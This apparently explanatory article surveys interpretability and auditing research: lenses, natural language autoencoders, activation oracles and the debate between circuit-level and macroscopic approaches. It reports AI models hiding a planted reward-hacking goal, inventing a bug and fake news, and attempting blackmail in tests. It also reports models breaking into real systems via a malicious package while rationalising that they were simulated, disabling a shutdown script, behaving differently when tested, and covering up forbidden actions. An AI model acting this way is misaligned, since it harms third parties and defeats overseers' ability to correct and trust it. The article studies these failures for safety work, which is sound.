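The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens, so it can't name a concept such as photosynthesis, which Claude's vocabulary splits into several tokens. At best it lists "phot". Gurnee and colleagues therefore developed a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write passages that lead up to it without using it, and averaged the model's activations just before the word would appear. Using the template lens to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. The ordinary J-lens couldn't do this, because neither name is a single token. But the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes skips ahead to the answer.

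A list of words also doesn't show how the words are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could describe a fact the model is using or one it is rejecting. A list containing "false" and "user" wouldn't show whether the model meant to deceive the user or thought the user was mistaken. The researchers suspect that the workspace has structure that the J-lens misses, and they don't yet know what causes a representation to enter the workspace.

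These gaps make the J-lens less useful for alignment audits, where researchers have used it to look for unspoken plans. The researchers also warn that a harmful behaviour could become automatic with enough training. The model might then carry it out without using the J-space, just as it breaks lines at the right length without any numbers appearing there.

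## What audits of real models have shown

Developers audit a model to find out whether it is safe to release, or why it has already misbehaved. An audit is a practical test of any description of a model, because the auditor has to explain what one model did and can often check the explanation against training data or a further experiment. In the best-documented cases, auditors have combined descriptions at different scales. They formed a hypothesis from a readout of the model's general state, then found evidence of a different kind that confirmed or weakened it.

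### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that describes activations in sentences, whereas the J-lens only lists words. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, like a sparse autoencoder, but the compressed version is a piece of text. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

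- The verbaliser receives an activation **h** in place of an ordinary token and writes a description of it, less than 500 tokens long.
- The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector **ĥ**.

Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average reconstruction error:

error = E[|**h** − **ĥ**|²]

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. If a description leaves out something important, the reconstructor can't recover it, and the reward falls. The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained:

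variance explained = 1 − error / (error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the score is 0.7. The NLAs in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

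The descriptions contain some false claims. One description of a couplet about a rabbit included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Claims about general themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. These results cover only claims about the prompt, which are easier to check than claims about the model's plans because anyone can compare them with the original text.

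Editing such a claim is one way to test it. At the end of the couplet's first line, the description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". So the description captured something that influenced the output, though not the whole plan.

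### Two puzzles in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the NLA descriptions referred to the user as a native Russian speaker even before the message mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They found the same pattern in four other transcripts, each with a different language.

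The model seemed to focus so heavily on the user's "real" language that the researchers suspected someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched for such data and found it. A macroscopic description of how the model represented the user led them to the likely cause without anyone tracing a circuit.

The other case needed both scales. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could look like deception. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it used the tool and then relied on that answer. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the model had registered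 the discrepancy, not that it had planned to hide it.

An attribution graph supported this account. A feature for numbers ending in 91, from the earlier calculation, outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92, from the tool's output. The graph explains why the model answered 491, but not why it did not mention the conflict.

The J-lens readings for a scenario of this kind are easier to misread. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, "hiding" appeared before the tool returned anything, and "secret" appeared just afterwards. Someone who saw only these words might conclude that the model planned to deceive the user. The researchers attribute "hiding" to the model's instructions, which described tool calls as private.

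In other cases from the same audit, the readings matched the behaviour more closely. When Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in code and decided to invent one, "panic" appeared at the comma where it changed course. "Fake" appeared on the verb "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In an audit of Opus 4.5, the model ignored alarming search results about Anthropic and made up good news to report instead. The J-lens gave "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading the results, which the auditor had indeed fabricated. These words help explain why the model ignored the results, but not why it made up others.

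### Asking questions about activations

An NLA describes whatever helps to rebuild an activation, which may not be what an auditor wants to know. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, took a different approach and trained models to answer questions about activations. An auditor can give an activation oracle some activations from a suspect model and ask, for example, what secret word it is hinting at. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation **v**, and the method adds **v** to the placeholder's own activation **h**, after scaling it to the same length:

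**h**′ = **h** + |**h**| × **v** / |**v**|

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. These include questions about the instructions a model has received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activations. NLAs need no labelled answers after their initial training on summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also point out that a question can suggest its own answer. If an auditor asks whether a model represents the user as Russian, an oracle could give a plausible reply without using the activation.

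Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, each of 20 models gave hints about a word it was trained never to state. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, the models followed hidden instructions, which the oracle identified 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Oracles matched or beat the best interpretability baseline on all four auditing tasks, and the best method of any kind on three. However, they often gave wrong answers without indicating how uncertain they were.

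Later tests were less encouraging. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* argues that many successes come from text inversion, in which an oracle works out the words near an activation and answers from those. On three tasks where text inversion couldn't help, the released oracles for Qwen3 performed at or near chance. For instance, an oracle asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem from the activations gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was.

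Part of the failure may be easy to correct. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that Qwen-based oracles often answer "No" by default. On one test for sycophancy, an oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, but the relative scores it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated the two kinds of case with an AUROC of 0.83. Sampling ten answers for each secret word and keeping only the words on which at least eight agreed raised accuracy from 47% to 94%, but left only 19% of the cases. Even with better training, the oracles hallucinated frequently, and reading the model's written reasoning often led to the same insight as the oracles did.

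### Finding a planted goal

In an auditing game, researchers give a model a known flaw and see whether an auditor can find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits the biases of reward models and conceals this goal. Its creators had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 such biases, then taught it to act on 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. To win, the auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the model's odd behaviours all came from exploiting what it had learned about reward models.

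Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared agents that had natural language autoencoders (NLAs) with agents that had only other tools, including sparse autoencoders and conversation with the model. Agents with NLAs won 12–15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents without NLAs won less than 3% of the time.

The sparse autoencoders gave agents features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. The NLAs helped agents see what the odd behaviours had in common, which is what a macroscopic description is supposed to do. They did not help agents find significantly more of those behaviours.

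But features may still be large enough to represent such a goal. In earlier work, agents had won with a sparse autoencoder trained on the planted documents. The one in this comparison was trained only on generic text, so its dictionary probably lacked the relevant entry. The NLA had also started as a copy of the altered model, so it had indirectly learned from those documents. The output of another NLA, trained on a later layer, mentioned specific biases but not the general concept. When agents could search the text from the model's first stage of training, a plain search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

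The J-lens also detected the planted goal. "Reward" and "bias" were among its top 25 words at the start of the model's responses, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the goal.

Another experiment shows why such words are hard to interpret. The same researchers studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then became misaligned more generally. As the model began to answer ordinary programming requests, the J-lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick". These words had already appeared earlier in training, after the model had read documents about cheating but before it learned to cheat. They may therefore have reflected either a subject the model had recently learned about or a disposition to act on it, and the J-lens can't distinguish between the two.

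Altered models may also be easier to audit than natural ones because, as Karvonen and colleagues note, the brief training that creates them changes only a few things. In these games, researchers also have an unaltered model for comparison and a correct answer to judge the auditor against.

### Evaluation awareness

Tests of a model's alignment are informative only if the model behaves in them as it would in real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Some models write in their reasoning that they may be in a test, but others could behave differently in tests without giving any such sign.

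Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to measure Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested. In each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and described the activation at each one. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two of 50 transcripts of real programming work at Anthropic (4%) met this criterion, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated 4% as an approximate noise floor. Measured awareness exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never expressed awareness in words.

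The gap between 4% and 5% means little by itself. With only two positives in 50 transcripts, the true noise floor could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%. The counting rule also magnifies errors. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. The larger differences are more convincing. Anthropic reports that measured awareness was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while programming, and below 1% in real conversations on Anthropic's website.

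As expected, the measure also rose when the researchers steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, it fell or stayed the same on all of them. But the measure doesn't reliably estimate how often the model recognises a test. In a blackmail scenario, the model's output mentioned suspicion of a test more often than the NLA detected it, partly because the 50 tokens usually missed the relevant passage.

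The most direct test of whether this awareness makes models behave better comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, features for suspicious content and for AI safety grew stronger during the model's training. When Anthropic suppressed such features, the model mentioned being in a test much less often and sometimes misbehaved more. Even then, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, it behaved at least about as well as earlier models, and usually better. The features accounted for only a small part of the variation in its behaviour from one attempt to the next.

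The J-lens study repeated this kind of test with six versions of the blackmail scenario. The researchers removed the vectors for about 30 words, such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The model then stated that the scenario was a test in 3% of trials, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials (7%), up from none. The increase in blackmail is more informative, since removing the vector for "fake" could simply make it harder for the model to write about fakery. In the other 93% of trials, the model still didn't attempt blackmail, usually because it reasoned that blackmail was wrong.

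Evaluation awareness therefore explains some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour, but probably not most of it. The effect doesn't require a deliberate strategy, because recognising a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles. Even a partial effect is a problem for outside testers. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research found low rates of deception in Sonnet 4.5 but couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness was partly responsible. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, although this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

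### The cybersecurity incidents

The hardest case so far is Anthropic's investigation of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

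Anthropic first concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise, but it later withdrew this explanation. When investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as real.

Much of the investigation relied on resampling, in which the investigators went back to a point in a transcript, changed the text, and let the model continue from there. Just before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, they added evidence that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. It abandoned its original route only after an unambiguous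 statement that the target was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of cases. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped the model 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

The same method gave a clearer explanation of why Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's. The investigators tested whether the model's actions depended on the company being real or on the model having permission.

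| Information added to the transcript | Attempts that acted on the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, mostly just reading |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The model's behaviour changed in response to evidence of permission but not evidence of reality. This simple causal account has only two large-scale variables, and the investigators tested it without looking inside the model. But adding a sentence to a prompt can change many things at once, so we can't tell from this result how the network represents permission or whether the same mechanism operates in other situations.

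Interpretability tools contributed less. Anthropic applied NLAs and the template lens to Mythos 5's transcript to see whether the model's internal state matched its written reasoning. Words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", were slightly more active where the model called the environment simulated (11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in similar text). For 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where its reasoning described the environment as simulated, the NLA descriptions treated the environment as real. The investigators also asked the model whether its actions could cause real harm. In 103 of 2,430 answers that denied this (4%), the NLA descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model was rationalising.

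Anthropic calls this evidence weakly suggestive. A description such as "building a justification for continuing" could summarise what the model was writing at the time, even if the model had no hidden doubt. The control was somewhat better for the internal research model that broke into another company's systems. The NLAs gave a stable sign of rationalisation in ten of 210 answers in which the model said it wouldn't attack real targets but continued anyway, and no reliable sign in answers where it accepted that the targets were real and stopped. The investigators said they trusted the models' written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

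The investigators summarised the misbehaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness. Both are macroscopic descriptions of how the models behaved, not of any variable found inside them. The investigators found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. Milder forms occurred in roughly 2–4% of training episodes and did not become more common as training went on. A version of Mythos 5 trained on more exercises in respecting limits averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released version. Anthropic had removed some exercises of this kind from the model's training, and concluded that this was a mistake that had probably contributed to the misbehaviour.

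None of Anthropic's pre-release audits had revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of being real. Better readouts would not have solved this problem, because an auditor can read only the activations that a test produces. NLAs also become impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, while the runs in these incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours. A model may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger that mechanistic methods can detect but the model can't describe.

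## Whether to start from the small parts or the large ones

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether research groups should spend years on neurons and circuits or on larger-scale variables. Auditors don't have to choose, because they can combine whatever tools seem to work on the model at hand. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both used to work towards explaining whole networks from their smallest parts. DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it had changed direction, and Anthropic did so a year later.

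### Circuits as a foundation

Olah argues for starting small mainly because researchers easily fool themselves. In *Interpretability Dreams*, he thought that anyone who starts with a plausible large-scale hypothesis will probably find support for it, even if it is wrong, because a network does a lot of computation that correlates with the hypothesis. He admitted that studying tiny parts seems strange when the questions people care about are so much larger.

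His example is a detector for dog heads. Image classifiers reliably have one, so a researcher might look for it by training a linear probe on each layer. In the layer just before the detector, the network has detected snouts, fur and eyes but hasn't combined them yet. Suppose each of these appears independently in 5% of images without dogs. All three then appear together in only one such image in 8,000, so a probe that adds them up will hardly ever be wrong. The researcher will conclude that this layer detects dog heads, even though the probe itself combined the features. A probe for deception could succeed in the same way, by combining signs of secrecy and falsehood that the model never combines.

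Olah compared circuits to the foundations of mathematics. Mathematicians seldom work from axioms, and programmers seldom think in machine instructions, but both can go back to those to check a claim. He wanted researchers to do most of their work with larger abstractions and to use circuits to verify those abstractions or translate between them. If a circuit is small enough, researchers can settle a claim about its behaviour mathematically.

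However, mathematicians used calculus successfully for more than a century before anyone gave it rigorous foundations, although the later work did expose mistakes. Programmers have compilers that translate code into machine instructions exactly and automatically, but nobody can translate "this model is honest" into circuits. At present, therefore, researchers can't use circuits to settle the questions that Olah most wanted to answer.

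### The weather analogy

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that researchers should stop expecting to build such a foundation. They regard AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through many weak connections. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott want interpretability to start from higher-level properties too, and recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop.

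The analogy with weather supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. Forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. The equations come from the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, which physicists had tested in many other settings. Physicists can also explain why forecasters can ignore individual molecules. Near the ground, a molecule typically travels less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre between collisions, so averages over any small region of air become stable almost at once. Where averages over a cell aren't enough, as with clouds, forecasters add approximations based partly on the physics of droplets. Nobody has found comparable equations for a language model's honesty, or shown which details of the model such equations could leave out.

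History offers more support for Hendrycks and Hiscott. Scientists wrote down the equations of fluid motion before they agreed that molecules existed, which was possible because they could measure pressure and temperature reliably. A macroscopic science of neural networks could also come before an understanding of the small parts, but it would need instruments that people had good reason to trust.

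Hendrycks and Hiscott also make an argument about compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up less than a kilobyte. If such a short explanation were enough, they argue, developers could probably have built a much simpler model. They add that shortening an explanation discards unusual cases, where the risks often are.

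This is a good objection to a short explanation of everything a model does, but a weaker one to a short explanation of one property, because a gas has a temperature even though a thermometer reading can't reproduce the gas. The concern that circuit diagrams leave out rare exceptions also applies to the alternative they recommend, and it applies much more strongly to a single direction. A steering direction for the largest Gemma 3 model has 5,376 numbers and takes up about 11 kilobytes, compared with about 54 gigabytes for the model's 27 billion weights.

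Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. They take this to mean that the organisation of the parts matters more than any part in isolation. But there can also be a simple microscopic explanation. Suppose neurons A and B each copy the same input, and the output is on if either of them is on. Removing either neuron alone changes nothing, but removing both turns the output off. A researcher who knew this circuit could explain why the behaviour survives one removal and predict which removals would end it.

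Their final argument is the field's record, which they considered close to worthless as of May 2025. In one case, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that did one task. Those parts explained less when the format of the task changed slightly. In another, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, but a different collection of text gave a different pattern. They also cite the failure of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most. That failure is weak evidence about mechanistic work, because saliency maps don't identify neurons or circuits.

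*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes this record. It credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models, an alternative to transformers, and says that causal abstraction improved methods for steering language models. But most of its examples are improvements in model performance, and Hendrycks and Hiscott are mainly concerned with safety. The 2026 audits are more relevant to their concern, but the tool that contributed most to those audits was the natural language autoencoder, which describes a whole activation at once and is closer to the methods they favour than to circuit analysis.

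### Plausible explanations of random networks

Both sides think the other is likely to find patterns that aren't there, and evidence from random networks gives both reason to worry. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any learned mechanism that a method finds in one is a false positive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases of such false positives from linear probes, as Olah would expect, but also from sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits.

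The original salmon result came from the simple error of testing many points in the brain scan without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise give about 50 false discoveries, and a standard correction removes most of them. Méloux and colleagues are more concerned about results that are far above chance but no better than those from a random network.

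For example, they trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an early language model. The probes did much better than guessing. But probes also did better than guessing on copies of BERT with random weights, presumably because even a random network gives "dreadful" and "delightful" different activations, and the probe can learn which is which.

To catch this, Méloux and colleagues propose a test that works with almost any method:

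1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Make B copies of the network that keep its architecture but not the mechanism in question, for instance by randomising the weights.
3. Apply the same method to every copy and count how many score at least as high as the real network.
4. Calculate p = (1 + that number) / (B + 1).

A low p means that random copies seldom do as well. With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, about 0.048, just below the usual threshold. With 100 copies, it is about 0.01. When the team ran the test on BERT with 100 copies, no layer's score for film reviews was significantly higher than the random copies' scores. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers' scores were.

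The choice of copies determines what the test can show. Randomising every weight tests whether training made any difference. Keeping the vectors for individual words and randomising only the layers tests whether the layers contribute anything beyond those vectors. Researchers can shuffle the labels to test whether the method also detects arbitrary categories. They can also use checkpoints from partway through training.

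Méloux and colleagues applied this to other researchers' macroscopic claim that language models contain a map of the world. Their evidence was that a linear probe can predict the latitude and longitude of a place from the model's activations on its name. Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment on Pythia-160M, a small open model, and compared it with 100 copies that had the original word vectors but random layers. They scored each probe by R², the share of the variation in location that it predicts.

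Before any layer processed them, the word vectors gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations. So the claim holds in a weaker form, since much of the apparent map is already in the word vectors and the layers improve it a little. In a comparison with random guessing, the whole map would have seemed to come from the layers.

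Besides passing this test, they want researchers to say how well the best explanation fits, whether other explanations fit equally well, and whether the claim is about cause or only correlation. An R² near 0.45 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. A model that represented only each place's continent might also score quite well, and researchers could check this by testing whether the probe can order cities within one country. The probe also can't show whether the model uses the map. To find out, researchers would have to move a city's activation eastwards, for example, and see whether the model's answer about its time zone changed.

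These results support Olah's warning about top-down searches. But they undermine his assumption that small-scale claims are safe to build on, especially since tiny networks can have thousands of incompatible circuits that all pass the usual tests. Researchers need the same controls whether they start from the small parts or the large ones.

### Whether features are the right unit

Methods for finding features can also find them in random networks, where training did not create them. Lewis Smith raises a different worry in *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024), that a trained network might do important things without using features at all.

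Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions in activation space. The strong feature hypothesis is that networks represent everything this way, and that each direction has a meaning people can understand in isolation. If that were true, a large enough list of features would completely describe a model. Proposals to make models safe by checking every feature depend on this hypothesis.

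One of Smith's reasons for doubt is that some variables make sense only as part of a procedure. A program that repeats a step five times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. Researchers who label a feature by looking at the text that activates it could easily miss a variable like this.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a deeper reason. He argued that a system can have knowledge without storing it anywhere in particular, and he called such knowledge tacit. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, might prefer one move to another after searching through positions up to 200 moves ahead. Some variable must record which move it chose, but the reason for the choice may exist only in the search as a whole. Similarly, many animals behave as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. They do this through many separate behaviours,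 and nothing inside them needs to represent the goal.

If a language model pursued a goal tacitly, a complete list of its features would have no entry for the goal. This is a problem for Olah's hope of covering all of a model's behaviour by going through its features. It is equally a problem for representation engineering, because there would be no direction for the goal either. Smith uses chess to show that tacit knowledge is possible, and doesn't expect to find a literal tree search inside a language model. Nobody knows how much tacit knowledge language models have.

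Researchers could still describe such a model macroscopically. They could predict its actions by treating it as if it had the goal, then change the circumstances and see whether its actions still serve that goal. Anthropic's investigators did something similar and found that Claude Opus 4.7 responded to evidence about permission but not to evidence that the target was real.

In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that the hypothesis is simply wrong and that the title should have said so. Saying that a model understands dogs by activating a dog feature doesn't explain how that feature comes to be about dogs. Smith thinks this depends on what the feature does in the rest of the network, and that researchers should therefore study functions first and use them to interpret representations. This view is compatible with a version of Olah's programme in which circuits are the basic units and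 features are sometimes a by-product.

### Choosing methods by their results

DeepMind's team decided not to commit to either starting point. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels, Smith and colleagues propose choosing a problem that matters for safety and then using whatever method makes measurable progress on it. The real goal, which they call the North Star, usually concerns future models, so researchers need a proxy task, an objective test on current models that should track progress towards the goal.

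Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model to suppress this awareness, its misalignment rate on existing tests rose from 0% to about 8%. They did this without a complete account of how the model recognises a test. Sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary steering, despite years of work on them.

The DeepMind researchers had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They measured progress mainly by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations with a given number of features. The scores improved, but the researchers couldn't say how much error was acceptable or what a better score would make possible. They learned much more when they tried to use the features for practical tasks, such as detecting harmful prompts, and found that simple probes worked better. They still consider autoencoders useful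 for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

They also recommend trying simple methods first. In one of their experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned while working through a series of maths problems that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first, rather than driven by self-preservation. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its internals.

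Nanda and colleagues acknowledge the main risk, that people will optimise for the proxy and lose sight of the goal. A lie detector that detects only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test and still miss strategic deception. But proxy tasks don't have to be narrow. Finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model is a proxy task, and it directly tests whether people can understand what is happening inside it.

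*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that methods aimed at understanding require more resources than methods that only use a model's text, so judging both by the same score will eliminate any that don't quickly prove useful. For example, when Olsson and colleagues described induction heads in 2022, the discovery would probably not have improved any score on a safety task, but it later helped people design better models. A commenter on DeepMind's post made a similar point about Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used.

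The team concedes that some of the most important discoveries may come from undirected research, but its members disagree about how much there should be. They suggest that researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, often about two weeks, and then check whether the results help with any real task. Researchers may continue after that, but they should decide to do so consciously. The team thinks many researchers persist too long with unproductive ideas.

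Proxy tasks also do little to support a claim such as "the model never lies", because they only test for failures that someone has already thought of. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues that errors in the best current tools rule out very confident conclusions, and that interpretability should be one safeguard among several. That is a sensible way to use imperfect tools, but it gives up the kind of guarantee that made complete lists of features attractive.

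### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's team held longer than DeepMind's to the goal of fully explaining how models work. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had shifted much of its effort to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also studying what he calls model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Until recently, people could learn a lot about a model's plans by reading its reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also broken into real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and developers need to find out why.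 To do so, they often need to know what the model was thinking when it acted, or which parts of its situation affected its decision.

The team has also found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and easier to turn activations into text, as natural language autoencoders do. Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

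This reverses the order that Olah recommended in 2023, which was to establish the small-scale account first so that researchers could be confident in their abstractions. Anthropic is now using the abstractions before that account is complete. Doing so carries the risk Olah described, because a monitor's output can sound convincing even if it doesn't describe what the model is doing. The signs of rationalisation in Mythos 5 were ambiguous in this way.

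Anthropic and DeepMind have reached similar positions, but they work differently. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful during the research. His team at Anthropic tends to start with a question, such as what the Assistant persona is, and try many tools until it has an answer. Anthropic still lists basic science among its priorities.

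The timing of these changes is awkward because, two months before Lindsey's announcement, Cammarata argued that neurons are readable after all. Cammarata also argued that the prospects for explaining networks from their parts were much better than most people had thought. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's own fellowship programme, reached a similar view of neurons.

### Disagreements about facts and about time

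Some of these disagreements are about how networks work, and experiments could settle them.

| Position | Factual claim it relies on | Evidence that should weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Start from circuits | Claims about small parts are easier to verify than claims about large ones. | In networks with known mechanisms, circuit analysis gives wrong answers as often as top-down searches do. |
| Start from higher-level properties | Microscopic work won't pay off in large models. | Circuit analysis repeatedly solves safety problems that probes and steering can't. |
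| Choose methods by progress on tasks | Success on current tasks carries over to future models. | Methods that win on proxy tasks keep failing on the next generation of models. |
| Describe cognition at several levels now | These descriptions can be reliable without a full account underneath. | Monitors based on text miss misbehaviour that circuit analysis finds. |
| Don't treat features as the basic unit | Networks hold important knowledge that no feature represents. | Ever larger dictionaries converge on one fixed set of features that accounts for the model's behaviour. |

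The first of these tests would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could train networks with a known mechanism, mix them with random networks, and have separate teams analyse them from the top down and from the bottom up. Smith says that nobody has found the kind of convergence described in the last test, even in toy models. DeepMind's team has said it would change its mind about any complex method, including complete reverse-engineering, that demonstrably worked on an important task.

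Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts, because they depend on how much time is left before AI systems become dangerous. Nanda and colleagues say their argument assumes this could happen fairly soon. They don't think ambitious reverse-engineering is useless or want everyone to stop doing it.

The choice depends partly on how soon dangerous systems arrive. Suppose a complete microscopic account would take ten years, has a 50% chance of success, and would be worth ten times as much for safety as near-term tools. Suppose the tools have an 80% chance of working and will be ready before dangerous systems arrive. If working tools have a value of 1, their expected value is 0.8. The complete account has an expected value of 5 if dangerous systems arrive in fifteen years, but 0 if they arrive in three. A group that can do only one of the two should choose the complete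 account if it thinks there is more than a 16% chance of having the full ten years.

Two groups could therefore agree on all the evidence about circuits and still make opposite choices, because one puts the chance at 10% and the other at 30%. The ten-year figure is also uncertain. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Cammarata wants AI agents to run many experiments on neurons, and if that cut the time from ten years to two, even people who expect dangerous systems soon would have a reason to start with the small parts.
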